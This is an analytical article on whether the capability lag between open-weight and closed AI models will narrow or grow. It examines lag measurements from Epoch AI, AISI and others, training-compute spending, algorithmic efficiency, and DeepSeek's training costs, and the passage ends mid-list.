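# Will the capability gap between open-weight and closed AI models close or widen?

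## What is being forecast and where the gap stands now

An open-weight AI model is a model whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The parameters, or weights, are the numbers that a developer adjusts during training and that fix how the model turns an input into an output; the largest models have trillions of them. A closed model is one that people can use only through its developer's own service or a licensed partner's, while the weights stay private. (Open-weight is a looser term than open source: a developer may publish the weights and keep the training data and code to itself.)

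The best publicly available models have nearly always been closed, and open-weight models have reached the same level some months later. Forecasters disagree about whether that delay will grow, shrink or persist. The answer matters for security because once weights are public, the developer can no longer monitor users or withdraw the model, and others can remove its safeguards. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models for dangerous abilities. Its paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) describes the delay as time for people who defend computer networks to prepare. The delay also matters to buyers. In April, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that benchmarks models, rated three Chinese open-weight models as comparable to leading closed ones at between one-sixth and half of the price.

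### Who builds the models, and how

Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (GPT) and Google (Gemini), all American companies, make the leading closed models. Most of the strongest open-weight models come from China, where the main developers are Moonshot (Kimi), Z.ai (GLM), DeepSeek, Alibaba (Qwen) and Xiaomi (MiMo). Amazon's Ergo is the strongest American open-weight model.

The gap between open and closed models is now largely a gap between Chinese and American companies, so measurements of the two are easily confused. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that every model at the frontier (the highest capability of any publicly available model at a given date) since 2023 came from the United States, and that Chinese models trailed by seven months on average. That average includes closed Chinese models and excludes Meta's Llama, an American series that led the open-weight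 field for part of 2024. Some companies have also released both open and closed models. Meta offered its Muse Spark model of April 2026 only as a service, Alibaba publishes some Qwen models and keeps others closed, and OpenAI released the weights of a mid-sized model, gpt-oss-120b, in August 2025.

Developers train a model in two stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection. Z.ai used 28.5 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words) for GLM-5, according to *GLM-5 Scales Up*. In post-training, the developer makes the model useful, largely through reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks and the developer's software adjusts it according to how well it did. Post-training alone can now produce a new flagship. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes Z.ai's August 2026 statement that GLM-5.3 had the same pre-trained base as GLM-5.2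 and that every gain came from post-training. Moonshot did much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro, a three-trillion-parameter model. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) describes it as a post-trained version of July's Kimi K3.

The usual measure of a training run's size is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations it takes, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, took $6.6 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, though it labels this figure speculative. It estimates $5.8 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, about an eleventh as much, for Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released the following January. Yet the two models score within two points of each other on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch's single scale of model capability.

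One likely reason the smaller run came so close is better algorithmic efficiency, meaning more capability from a given amount of compute. Forecasters often multiply training compute by algorithmic efficiency and call the product effective compute. Another possible reason is distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Much of the disagreement is about how much of the catching-up each one explains.

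### Lag and score gap

There are two ways to say how far behind open-weight models are. The lag is a length of time: how long after the first closed model reached some level of capability did the first open-weight model reach it? The score gap is a difference in points between the best closed and the best open-weight model on one date. If the frontier rises at a steady rate $r$ and the lag is $L$, the score gap $G$ is roughly

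$$G \approx r \times L.$$

According to Epoch AI, the ECI frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models (models that work through a problem at length before answering). At that rate, a four-month lag means a score gap of about 4.7 points. If the frontier rose twice as fast, at 28 points a year, the same lag would mean a gap of 9.3 points, even though open-weight developers would take no longer to catch up.

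The time lag and the score gap can also move in opposite directions. If the frontier speeds up to 28 points a year while the lag falls from four months to three, the score gap rises from 4.7 points to 7. If the frontier instead slows to 6 points a year, Epoch's figure for models without reasoning, and the lag doubles to eight months, the score gap falls to 4 points. Two forecasters could therefore read the same data correctly and disagree about whether the gap is closing, because they use different measures.

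Changes of this size have happened. Epoch AI found that the best ECI score grew almost twice as fast over two recent years as over the two years before them, with the break in April 2024. With a constant lag, the score gap would have nearly doubled over that period. A forecast that "the gap" will widen is therefore ambiguous unless the gap is defined in either time or ECI points. The lag is more useful to a network defender who wants to know when a capability will be freely available. A buyer choosing between two models today cares more about the score gap, though how many points make a practical difference depends on the work.

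The measured lag also depends on the date of measurement. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated the lag of Kimi K3.1 Pro twice. When Moonshot published the weights on 4 November 2026, the model's score matched one that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days because no better open-weight model had come out. The lag grows by a day every day and drops when a stronger open-weight model is released. Figures taken only on release days are therefore lower than an average over all days.

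The lag also depends on which date counts as the release. Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October, twelve days before it published the weights. Counting from the unveiling would cut the lag to 52 days, but by the definition used here, the model was closed until outsiders could download it.

These figures all measure the age of the closed models that today's open-weight models have matched. Forecasters are trying to estimate how long open-weight developers will need to match today's best closed model. The two lags will differ if the pace of either side changes.

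### Current readings

Epoch AI has the longest series of overall measurements. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses the approach of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). A statistical model estimates the difficulty of each benchmark and the capability of each AI model together, so it can compare models that nobody has run on the same tests. In October 2025 Epoch reported that open-weight models had lagged by about three months on average since January 2023, or 7 ECI points. In May 2026 it reported a lag of four months, or 8 points, for the year to date. Eight points is roughly the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, two OpenAI models released about eight months apart.

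There is little evidence that the step from three months to four marks the start of a widening. The October figure before rounding was 3.5 months, with a 90% confidence interval from 1.1 to 5.3, so four months is well within the interval. The two estimates also cover different periods (almost three years against five months) and use different methods. In October Epoch averaged the time between the two curves across levels of capability. In May it measured, for each day, the age of the frontier model that the best open-weight model could match.

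Both figures also depend on a generous rule for what counts as a match. In the May analysis, Epoch recalculated the scores many times from random resamples of the benchmark results, and counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of the resamples. When Epoch required the open-weight model's best estimate to be strictly higher, the lag grew from four months to six. The generous rule probably explains most of an apparent mismatch in the headline. At 14 points a year, 8 points is almost seven months of progress, which is much closer to six months than to four.

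Epoch had published no newer overall lag by the end of October 2026, so the most recent reading is Raschka's, from 3 December. Raschka used Artificial Analysis's Progress Index, which compares models released years apart using item response theory, a statistical method from school testing. (The company's better-known Intelligence Index is harder to use for long comparisons because its tests change between versions.) Claude Fable 5.2 led the closed models with 368 points. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the Chinese and overall open-weight leader, had 337. Amazon Ergo, the American open-weight leader, had 323, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 177 days earlier. Ergo was therefore about six months behind the frontier and about three months behind Kimi K3.1 Pro. Its lag had been 175 days when Amazon released the weights on 1 December. Progress Index points and ECI points are on different scales, so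 score gaps on the two indexes can't be compared.

Raschka counts an open model as matching a closed one only when its score is equal or higher. By Raschka's count, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when it came out in July 2024. Epoch AI rated it level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best closed model at the time, because the difference of about two ECI points was not statistically significant. Whether the gap closed in the summer of 2024 therefore depends on the index and on the rule for a tie.

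The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) estimated a longer lag than Epoch did. It evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about 8 months behind the frontier. CAISI's estimate covers one model on benchmarks CAISI chose, whereas Epoch averaged the lag of whichever open-weight model was best each day.

Overall scores can hide larger lags on particular kinds of work, and cyber security is the best-measured case. In AISI's tests, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on 70 narrow tasks, such as finding a software flaw, as closed models released four months earlier. On cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model must attack from start to finish without help, it matched Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. AISI therefore puts the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. It treats the ranges as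 weaker evidence because there are fewer of them. The testers also made no special effort to get the best out of the open-weight models, so the results probably understate those models' abilities slightly.

In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* estimated a lag at the upper end of AISI's range for GLM-5.3. It uses the cyber version of the ECI, which Epoch AI built from about fifteen cyber benchmarks. The lag is also longer in at least one other field. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly.

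The ranges also show that a moderate lag can come with a large gap in scores. One of them simulates a 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert around 20 hours. NIST, the US standards agency, reported that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and GLM-5.2 step 11, while the strongest American models reached 28.5. Closed models had made an unusually large jump on such tasks in spring 2026, and AISI warned in July that its figures could not be used to predict whether open-weight models would repeat it. By December one of them had made much of that jump. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Moonshot's model matched an Anthropic model of June 2026 on three new, better-defended ranges, and that the lag has "broadly held".

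The lag also differs between public benchmarks, whose questions anyone can read, and private ones. In 2026 it was roughly 4 to 6 months on nine public benchmarks and roughly 8 to 10 months on eight private ones. Epoch AI's explanation, which is plausible, is that open-weight developers tune their models more aggressively to the public tests. If so, the headline lags of three or four months understate the gap on unfamiliar work. But the private benchmarks may overstate the lag, because testers who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, where a faulty set-up can lower a model's score without anyone noticing.

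Unreleased models are missing from every one of these comparisons. Closed developers sometimes hold back their strongest systems for reasons of safety or competition, so the distance between what the two sides have in the laboratory may be greater than the distance between what they have released. (Open-weight developers have unreleased models too, as Moonshot did for a time with Kimi K3.1 Pro.)

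The evidence conflicts on whether the lag has recently been shrinking or growing. AISI's cyber lag fell between 2025 and mid-2026, then stayed roughly level. Raschka's release-day lags fell from 130 days for DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 to 95 for Kimi K3 and 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, but these are selected flagships, and the most recent, Ergo, had a lag of 175 days. Epoch's average rose slightly. On both the public and the private benchmarks, the lag was shortest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 and had grown since. Most of the evidence fits a lag of three to eight months in 2026, but it is too mixed to support a confident statement about the trend.

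### The four forecasts

Some forecasters argue that the gap will widen because the rising cost of training compute will leave fewer developers able both to keep up with the frontier and to release their weights. Others argue that it will close because algorithms become more efficient and the improvements spread, soon putting each level of capability within reach of developers with much smaller budgets. A third forecast is that progress at the frontier will slow, open-weight models will catch up, and models will become commodities that buyers choose by price. A fourth is that the lag will last, with closed developers continuing to make breakthroughs and others continuing to copy them. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) timed the latest round of this cycle at about five to six months.

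## The case for a widening gap: the rising cost of compute

Forecasters who expect the gap to widen mostly point to the rising cost of compute. For about a decade, larger training runs have produced better models. The compute used in frontier runs grows several-fold every year, and so does the cost. A company that sells access to a closed model can pay for the next run out of its revenue or raise money against it, while a company that publishes its weights has less to spend because every hosting firm can sell the same model. If costs keep multiplying, few organisations that give weights away will be able to pay for frontier runs, and the rest will either fall behind or stop publishing their weights.

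*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), a paper from a developer of open-weight models, says that the gap between closed and open models "appears to be widening" and gives too little compute in post-training as one cause. To address this, DeepSeek gave its new model a post-training budget worth more than 10% of the cost of pre-training. The paper reports performance comparable to that of GPT-5, which was then almost four months old. By DeepSeek's own account, the lag was therefore about four months, close to Epoch AI's average.

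### What a frontier model costs

*The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimates the cost of the final training runs of 41 models, each among the ten largest by compute when it was released. That cost had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016, with a 90% confidence interval from 2.0 to 2.9. The estimates include only electricity and the share of the hardware's value used up by the run, which puts GPT-4, released by OpenAI in March 2023, at $40 million. Buying the hardware cost about $800 million. The smaller figure applies to a company that can reuse its chips for other work, and the larger figure applies to one that has to build a data centre first. If the trend continues, the largest runs will cost more than $1 billion by the start of 2027, and "only the most well-funded organizations" will be able to finance a frontier model.

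Growth looks faster in newer data. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November, puts growth at 3.5 times a year for frontier training costs and 5 times a year for training compute since 2020. Most of the difference arises because computing has become cheaper, with a dollar spent on AI chips buying about 49% more performance each year since 2023. Extrapolating from GPT-4's $40 million, a frontier training run would cost about $1 billion by the end of 2026 if costs grew 2.4 times a year, and more than $4.5 billion if they grew 3.5 times a year. Closed developers rarely disclose the resources a training run used, and Epoch AI noted in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) that it has limited data on their training compute after early 2025.

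The final run is also only part of the expense, because developers run many experiments first, some of which fail. Cottier and colleagues assumed that the total compute behind a model was between 1.2 and 4 times that of its final run. Epoch AI has since estimated that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went into experiments, and its *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) describes the same pattern at other developers. This matters to the forecast because a follower may be able to skip some of the experiments if the leader has already shown what works.

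### What each side spends

Epoch AI compared the 2025 accounts of Anthropic with those of two Chinese open-weight developers, Z.ai (known in China as Zhipu) and MiniMax. The figures are in millions of dollars and cover different parts of the year.

| | Anthropic, full year | Z.ai, first half | MiniMax, first three quarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 4,500 | 27 | 53 |
| Compute for research and training | 4,100 | 183 | 142 |
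| Compute for serving users | 2,700 | 9 | 38 |
| All expenses | 9,700 | 312 | 314 |

Scaled up to a full year, compute spending by the Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax totaled about $620 million, roughly an eleventh of Anthropic's $6.8 billion. On research and training compute alone, Anthropic outspent Z.ai by about 11 to 1 and MiniMax by about 22 to 1. These ratios are approximate because Anthropic's figures come from press reports of its projections, and the scaling ignores any growth in the Chinese companies' spending later in the year.

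The spending gap has grown in 2026. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter, and that spending has been growing fourfold a year. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion for the year, triple its 2025 budget. By the end of 2025 it was using the equivalent of 1.7 million Nvidia H100s (a standard AI chip), about 17 times as many as two years earlier. Z.ai's entire research and development budget for the first half of 2026, including salaries, was 2.13 billion yuan, or about $315 million. That was 33.6% more than a year earlier, according to ifeng's *智谱上半年营收9.54亿元，同比增长399.7%* (2026).

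Revenue largely explains which companies can keep paying for more compute. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from $13 billion to over $40 billion in the year to August. China's six leading AI companies together earn about 10% of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from AI, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

Some open-weight developers can still raise money, however. DeepSeek took its first outside investment in June 2026, about $7.4 billion at a valuation above $50 billion, according to Li (2026), in *Inside DeepSeek's US$7.4 billion funding raise*. Four months later it raised another $15 billion, after twice increasing its target, as Gonzalez (2026) reported in *China's AI leader DeepSeek raises $15B*. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding* gives a slightly higher total and lists state-backed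 institutions among the investors. DeepSeek raised the money mainly for computing power, according to Global Times' *DeepSeek plans to raise $15b in new funding round* (2026), and it is building a large data centre in Inner Mongolia.

Z.ai's revenue has also jumped. It took in about $140 million in the first half of 2026, and by August its revenue was running at $1.6 billion a year, according to Caixin's *智谱上半年营收9.54亿元增400% 8月ARR为16亿美元* (2026). DeepSeek and Z.ai can now pay for far larger training runs than they could in 2025. But DeepSeek's $15 billion would cover Anthropic's compute bill for only about four and a half months at its third-quarter rate.

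### Whether efficiency can make up the difference

A developer with less compute can try to use it more efficiently. In Epoch AI's essay *Keeping up with the GPTs* (April 2026), Anson Ho considers how far this can help a company with a tenth of the leaders' compute, which was roughly the position of Chinese and open-weight developers. Efficiency gains help such a company catch up only if they help the leaders less, because if both sides become twice as efficient, the company is still at a tenfold disadvantage.

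Ho thinks the leaders are probably better placed than smaller companies to invent better methods, although DeepSeek has produced several. Scarcity gives researchers at smaller companies a reason to try risky ideas that save compute, while a leader has more to lose if an idea fails in a run many times larger. But researchers often need a lot of compute to learn whether an idea works at scale, and some ideas, such as the Transformer (the design behind nearly all current language models), save a greater share of compute in larger runs. OpenAI and Google, which both have a lot of compute, developed the modern language model and the reasoning model. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic also earn around twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for purchasing power.

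The smaller companies can also copy the leaders' methods. With little public information, a small academic team came fairly close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's protein-structure system, within seven months. Several companies built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first, sometimes with several times less compute. But even a follower that understood a new method on the day of release would need perhaps three months to train a model with it, while the leader kept improving. Leaders also learn from followers, especially those that publish their weights. Ho adds that Z.ai and MiniMax still spend much more on experiments than on final training runs, so copying has not replaced their own research.

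Ho considers distillation the most promising method for followers and guesses that it reduces the compute they need severalfold, which would narrow a tenfold disadvantage but not remove it. Ho concludes that companies with a tenth of the compute "probably can't fully make up" the difference, but admits to having limited evidence and does not rule out a surprise. The argument's weakest point is that nobody has measured how much the three methods save together, since several modest savings could multiply to nearly tenfold.

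Ho gives reasons why the compute gap, and with it the capability gap, could grow in the near term, but does not predict outright that it will. Ho thinks the gap between American and Chinese developers is unlikely to narrow much over the next two to three years, because of export controls and the difficulty of expanding Chinese chip production, and is unsure what will happen after that. For open-weight models in particular, Ho thinks much depends on which companies choose to publish their weights. Google, for example, has the money for large training runs and publishes the weights of its Gemma models, but it keeps Gemini closed.

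Ho also quotes Tang Jie, the founder and chief scientist of Z.ai, who raised the possibility of a widening gap at a summit in Beijing in January. According to the translation in ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026), Tang said recent open-weight releases might make people think Chinese models had overtaken American ones, when in fact "our gap might still be widening". Tang's reason was that most American models are closed. This is a warning against judging the race by open releases, but Tang offered no measurement of the gap.

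At the same event, Lin Junyang, then the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, estimated that the United States had ten to a hundred times as much compute as China. Lin said American companies put a large part of their compute into research on next-generation models, while serving existing customers used up most of Qwen's. Lin put the chance of a Chinese company passing OpenAI or Anthropic within three to five years below 20%, according to The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now*. This forecast is about overtaking, so it is compatible with a lag that stays at four months.

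### How much lag a compute disadvantage produces

A simple model turns these ratios into months. Suppose that effective compute at the frontier multiplies by $g$ each year. A follower has $1/R$ of the leader's compute but uses each unit $e$ times as efficiently, so its effective compute is $e/R$ of the leader's. The leader was at that same level $L$ years ago, when its effective compute was $g^{-L}$ of what it is today. Therefore

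$$g^{-L} = \frac{e}{R}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad L = \frac{\log(R/e)}{\log g}.$$

Ho's figure of a tenfold disadvantage gives $R = 10$. The growth factor $g$ is Epoch's yearly growth factor for training compute, 5, multiplied by the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency. Estimates of that gain vary, so the table uses an illustrative 2.4, which makes $g = 12$. The last column shows the lags if algorithms did not improve.

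| Follower's efficiency advantage, $e$ | Lag if $g = 12$ | Lag if $g = 5$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (none) | 11 months | 17 months |
| 3 | 6 months | 9 months |
| 5 | 3 months | 5 months |

Epoch measured lags of four to six months in early 2026, depending on what counts as a match. These lags imply an $e$ of about 3 to 4.5 if $g$ is 12, and about 4.5 to 6 if $g$ is 5. Both ranges fit Ho's guess of a several-fold saving, but $e$ was chosen here to make the formula match the measured lag, so the fit does not confirm the model.

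The model also assumes that effective compute alone determines capability, that the frontier grows at a steady rate, that $R$ and $e$ stay fixed, and that both sides release their models as soon as they finish training. Closed developers don't always do so, and $e$ depends partly on the lag, since followers can distil only from models they can already use.

Even so, the formula shows that rising costs alone do not widen the gap. If both sides multiply their compute by five every year, $R$ stays the same and so does the lag. At a given $g$, the lag grows only if $R/e$ grows, which means the leaders' compute advantage must grow faster than the followers' relative efficiency. The lag increases logarithmically with $R/e$, so with $g = 12$, doubling $R/e$ adds a little over three months and tripling it adds about five.

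If every doubling of effective compute adds the same number of points, the score gap depends only on $R/e$. Faster growth on both sides then shortens the lag but doesn't change the score gap.

### The record so far

Judging by the spending figures, $R$ has been growing. Anthropic's compute budget has been quadrupling each year while Z.ai's research budget rose by a third, so the ratio between them may have tripled. With $e$ fixed and $g = 12$, that would add about five months to Z.ai's lag. The overall benchmarks showed no such change. Epoch's average barely moved, and the lag AISI measured on cyber security fell. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, expects American closed developers to draw clearly ahead. But in the newsletter's *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), Lambert called it "surprising" that their lead had not grown since the second half of 2025, given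 the differences in compute.

Part of the explanation may be that budgets have diverged much more than final training runs. OpenAI used about half of its 2025 compute to serve users, and much of the rest probably went into experiments. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took $2.1 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP to train and that GPT-5, released 29 months later, took about three times as much. If training compute had grown fivefold each year, it would have risen almost fiftyfold over that period. The GPT-5 estimate is speculative, but only a very large error could account for the difference. Before most of the 2026 figures were out, Ho guessed that the overall compute gap had not changed much either, and that this was why the capability gap had stayed level.

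A very large final run does not guarantee a lead. Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, had the largest known training run, at about $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP. DeepSeek-V3.2 came out less than five months later, used about $4.2 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, and scored one ECI point lower. With $e = 1$ and $g = 12$, its roughly 120-fold compute disadvantage should have meant a lag of almost two years. Ho thinks Grok 4 was probably inefficient for its size, which would make this comparison too favorable to DeepSeek.

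Followers have also improved without much more training compute. Kimi K2.5 came eight months after DeepSeek's updated R1 model of May 2025 and scored six ECI points higher, with less than one and a half times as much training compute. Most of that gain must have come from better methods, whether the followers' own or borrowed. Ho points out that reasoning models raised efficiency by an unusually large amount, at a time when every developer was still working out how to build them. If that gain was a one-off, $e$ may not keep rising as it did in 2025.

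Part of Lambert's explanation is that established benchmarks understate the gap. Chinese open-weight developers have enough talent and compute to keep pace on these benchmarks, and they focus on them slightly more than American developers do because good scores help them raise money and win users. Closed models tend to be more robust and useful than open models with similar scores. The longer lags on private benchmarks support this. If Lambert is right, the gap could already have widened somewhat in ways the usual indexes don't measure.

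Changes in funding also take time to affect models. Lambert expected Chinese open-weight developers to run into funding difficulties as early as the end of 2026, with the effect on their models following three to nine months later. DeepSeek's October funding round counts against the predicted funding difficulties, at least for DeepSeek. The delay also applies to the leaders, whose much larger 2026 budgets will partly pay for models released in 2027. The steady lag in early 2026 is therefore weak evidence about how current spending will affect the gap.

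The leaders' compute cannot keep outgrowing everyone else's indefinitely, though. Longer training runs have supplied about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, and Epoch AI expects that to stop around 2027, when runs reach roughly nine months and extending them further is no longer worthwhile. The compute used by OpenAI and Anthropic has also been growing faster than the world's total supply of AI compute, and was perhaps 15 to 20% of it at the end of 2025. In Epoch AI's illustration, a 20% share that grew a third faster than the total would reach about 80% within five years, after which the two companies' compute could grow little faster than the supply. If open-weight developers kept a constant share of the rest, $R$ would rise sixteenfold over those five years. With $g = 12$ and no change in $e$, that would add about 13 months to the lag.

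## The case for a closing gap: the spread of efficiency

The argument that the gap will close starts with algorithmic efficiency. Reaching a given level of capability takes less compute every year, so a model that only the richest companies could afford to train in 2023 is within many companies' budgets two or three years later. Better methods also spread as researchers publish them, take them to new employers, or work out how a finished product operates. Followers who know which ideas worked don't have to pay for the experiments that failed. On this view, a tenfold spending gap matters less than it seems, because the leaders spend much of their money on discoveries that their competitors soon learn about.

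### How fast training gets cheaper

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, made the estimate that most later work starts from. They gathered 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, noting each model's size, how much text it trained on, and how well it predicted the next piece of text in standard collections. Their starting point was a scaling law, an equation that predicts a model's error $L$ from its number of parameters $N$ and training tokens $D$:

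$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}.$$

$E$ is the error that no amount of training removes, and the other letters are constants. To capture progress, they let each parameter and each token count for more in later years, and fitted the growth rates to the data. They found that the compute needed to reach a given error halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. This means the compute needed falls by a factor of 2.8 each year, which people usually round to three.

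Newer estimates are mostly higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind the ECI, uses benchmark scores instead of prediction error. It first measures how much capability rises with compute within each of three Llama families, whose models share a training recipe. It then attributes any frontier progress beyond what the extra compute would predict to better methods and data. Its central estimate is that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 6 each year, but the range is 1 to 50, largely because the estimate differs across the three families.

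Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, addresses the gap more directly by estimating how quickly the compute needed to match a level of capability falls after someone first reaches it. For each of a series of benchmark scores, Scher fitted a line to the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model. Between 2023 and 2025, the compute needed fell 16-fold a year on the median line and nearly 60-fold a year on a weighted average. Catch-up can be faster than progress at the frontier because followers can train on a stronger model's outputs and know in advance that the goal is achievable.

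The individual trend lines ranged from a twofold saving a year to a 30,000-fold one, and later models may be more closely tuned to the benchmarks. Scher's overall guess is therefore lower than the title suggests. A critic who called the method unreliable still expected roughly a thirteenfold fall over the following year.

| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly saving | Range | Time for a tenfold saving |
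|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 2.8× | 1.5–64× | 27 months |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Mostly pre-training | 6× | 1–50× | 15 months |
| Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* | All training | 10× | 2–50× | 12 months |
| Scher | Catch-up, all training | 20× | 2–200× | 9 months |

The third row is Anson Ho's best guess from February 2026. The first row's range comes from the same essay, which recalculated it with newer data. Ho doesn't put much trust in any single number. The 2024 method falsely assumed that all developers were equally efficient at any given date. One critic has argued that dropping this assumption could make the estimated rate up to nine times slower.

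But simpler comparisons also suggest that training efficiency improves severalfold each year. OpenAI's small open-weight model gpt-oss-20b took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 did in 2020 but does far better on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Ho puts the gain at two- to fivefold a year. Running a model has also become cheaper. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that better algorithms cut that cost about threefold a year, after removing the effects of cheaper hardware and competition.

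### Why cheaper training doesn't close the gap by itself

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes two effects of efficiency gains that all developers share. In its model, the amount of compute a given sum buys depends on hardware, and the performance that compute yields depends on algorithms. When either improves, a given level of performance costs less, so more developers can afford it (the access effect). Each developer, including the leader, also gets more performance for the money it already spends (the performance effect).

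Suppose a leader spends $1 billion on a training run, a follower spends $100 million, and efficiency triples every year. After 25 months, the follower can match the leader's original model with another $100 million run. But if the leader also spends another $1 billion then, its new run will have ten times the effective compute of the follower's, as before.

The equation in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* shows what this does to scores. It sets a model's capability at $C = k\ln F + b$, where $F$ is training compute, $k$ is the payoff from more compute, and $b$ is the quality of the methods and data. If both sides have the same methods and data, $b$ cancels out:

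$$C_{\text{leader}} - C_{\text{follower}} = k \ln R,$$

where $R$ is again the leader's compute advantage. Shared progress therefore shortens the lag without changing the score gap, as the lag formula in the previous section also implied.

By the paper's figures, a tenfold compute disadvantage lowers a model's score by 0.39 points at the average $k$ of 0.168, and the frontier was rising by 0.55 points a year. A follower with that disadvantage and equally good methods should therefore be about eight months behind, or six to ten months depending on which Llama family's $k$ is used. Epoch measured a shorter lag of four to six months. To explain that lag at the average $k$, followers would need to be about two to three times as efficient as the leaders, somewhat less than the calculation in the previous section suggested.

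In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched frontier models from no more than a year earlier, an example of the access effect. This may be the most important fact about efficiency for network defenders, but it is weak evidence about whether open-weight developers will catch up with the best closed model.

Efficiency gains could close the gap in two ways. First, the leaders could hit a performance ceiling, as happened with software that reads handwritten digits, which has been more than 99% accurate since the early 2000s. Further efficiency gains would then help only those still below the ceiling. Second, followers could gain more than leaders from the spread of methods, which depends on how those methods spread.

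### How methods travel

Published papers are the oldest route by which efficiency gains spread. One example is the mixture-of-experts design, which splits parts of a model into many smaller networks and uses only a few of them for each token. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) traces the design from Google's GShard translation system in 2020, through the French company Mistral's Mixtral model, to a paper by DeepSeek in January 2024. DeepSeek then used the design in its V3 model. Google had paid for much of the early research, and anyone could read the results.

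Closed developers have since shared less about their methods. OpenAI described the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019, but disclosed almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. Pilz and colleagues concluded that new methods were by then spreading mainly through employees who changed companies, and partly through leaks and independent rediscovery.

Staff moves probably help Chinese open-weight developers less than they help others. Epoch AI cites researchers leaving OpenAI for Mistral, but notes that most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. The richest companies can also hire from everyone else.

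A follower can also reconstruct a method from hints. The academic team that approached AlphaFold 2's results within seven months knew that the system used attention (the central mechanism of the Transformer) on groups of related protein sequences and predicted the structure in a single trained system, but didn't know the detailed architecture or the training tricks. The team's system, RoseTTAFold, used perhaps half as much training compute as AlphaFold 2 and scored about 80% on a standard measure of structural accuracy, against AlphaFold 2's 90%. The general outline was enough to reach most of AlphaFold 2's accuracy, though the missing details probably accounted for some of the difference.

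Even an announcement that an approach worked, without details of how, is of some use to rivals, because they can assign their researchers to it instead of dividing them among several approaches that might fail.

Finally, open-weight developers share their methods with one another through technical reports. Other developers can learn a model's architecture by downloading it, but not how it was trained, so the accompanying report matters as much as the weights. DeepSeek's reports are among the most detailed.

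### DeepSeek as a worked case

DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, thanks to its mixture-of-experts design. It trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. A common rule of thumb puts training compute at six operations per active parameter per token, which gives

$$6 \times (37 \times 10^{9}) \times (14.8 \times 10^{12}) \approx 3.3 \times 10^{24}\ \text{FLOP}.$$

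Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released five months earlier, was trained on about the same number of tokens but used all of its 405 billion parameters for each token. By the same rule, it needed about eleven times as much compute. Willison's *DeepSeek v3* gives the same ratio for chip time, with 30.8 million GPU hours for Llama and 2.8 million for DeepSeek's model. Most of the saving in arithmetic therefore came from a design that Google had published four years earlier and DeepSeek had refined.

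DeepSeek put the cost of V3 at $5.576 million, the price of renting the chips for the training run at $2 per chip per hour. That figure leaves out salaries and earlier experiments, so it understates what DeepSeek spent to be able to train such a model. Even so, Interconnects judged V3 extremely good for the compute it used.

In May 2025 DeepSeek published a second paper on how it had trained V3 with only 2,048 H800s, a version of Nvidia's H100 made for the Chinese market. TechNode's *DeepSeek reveals cost-cutting methods for V3 large model training in new paper* (2025) lists the main ones:

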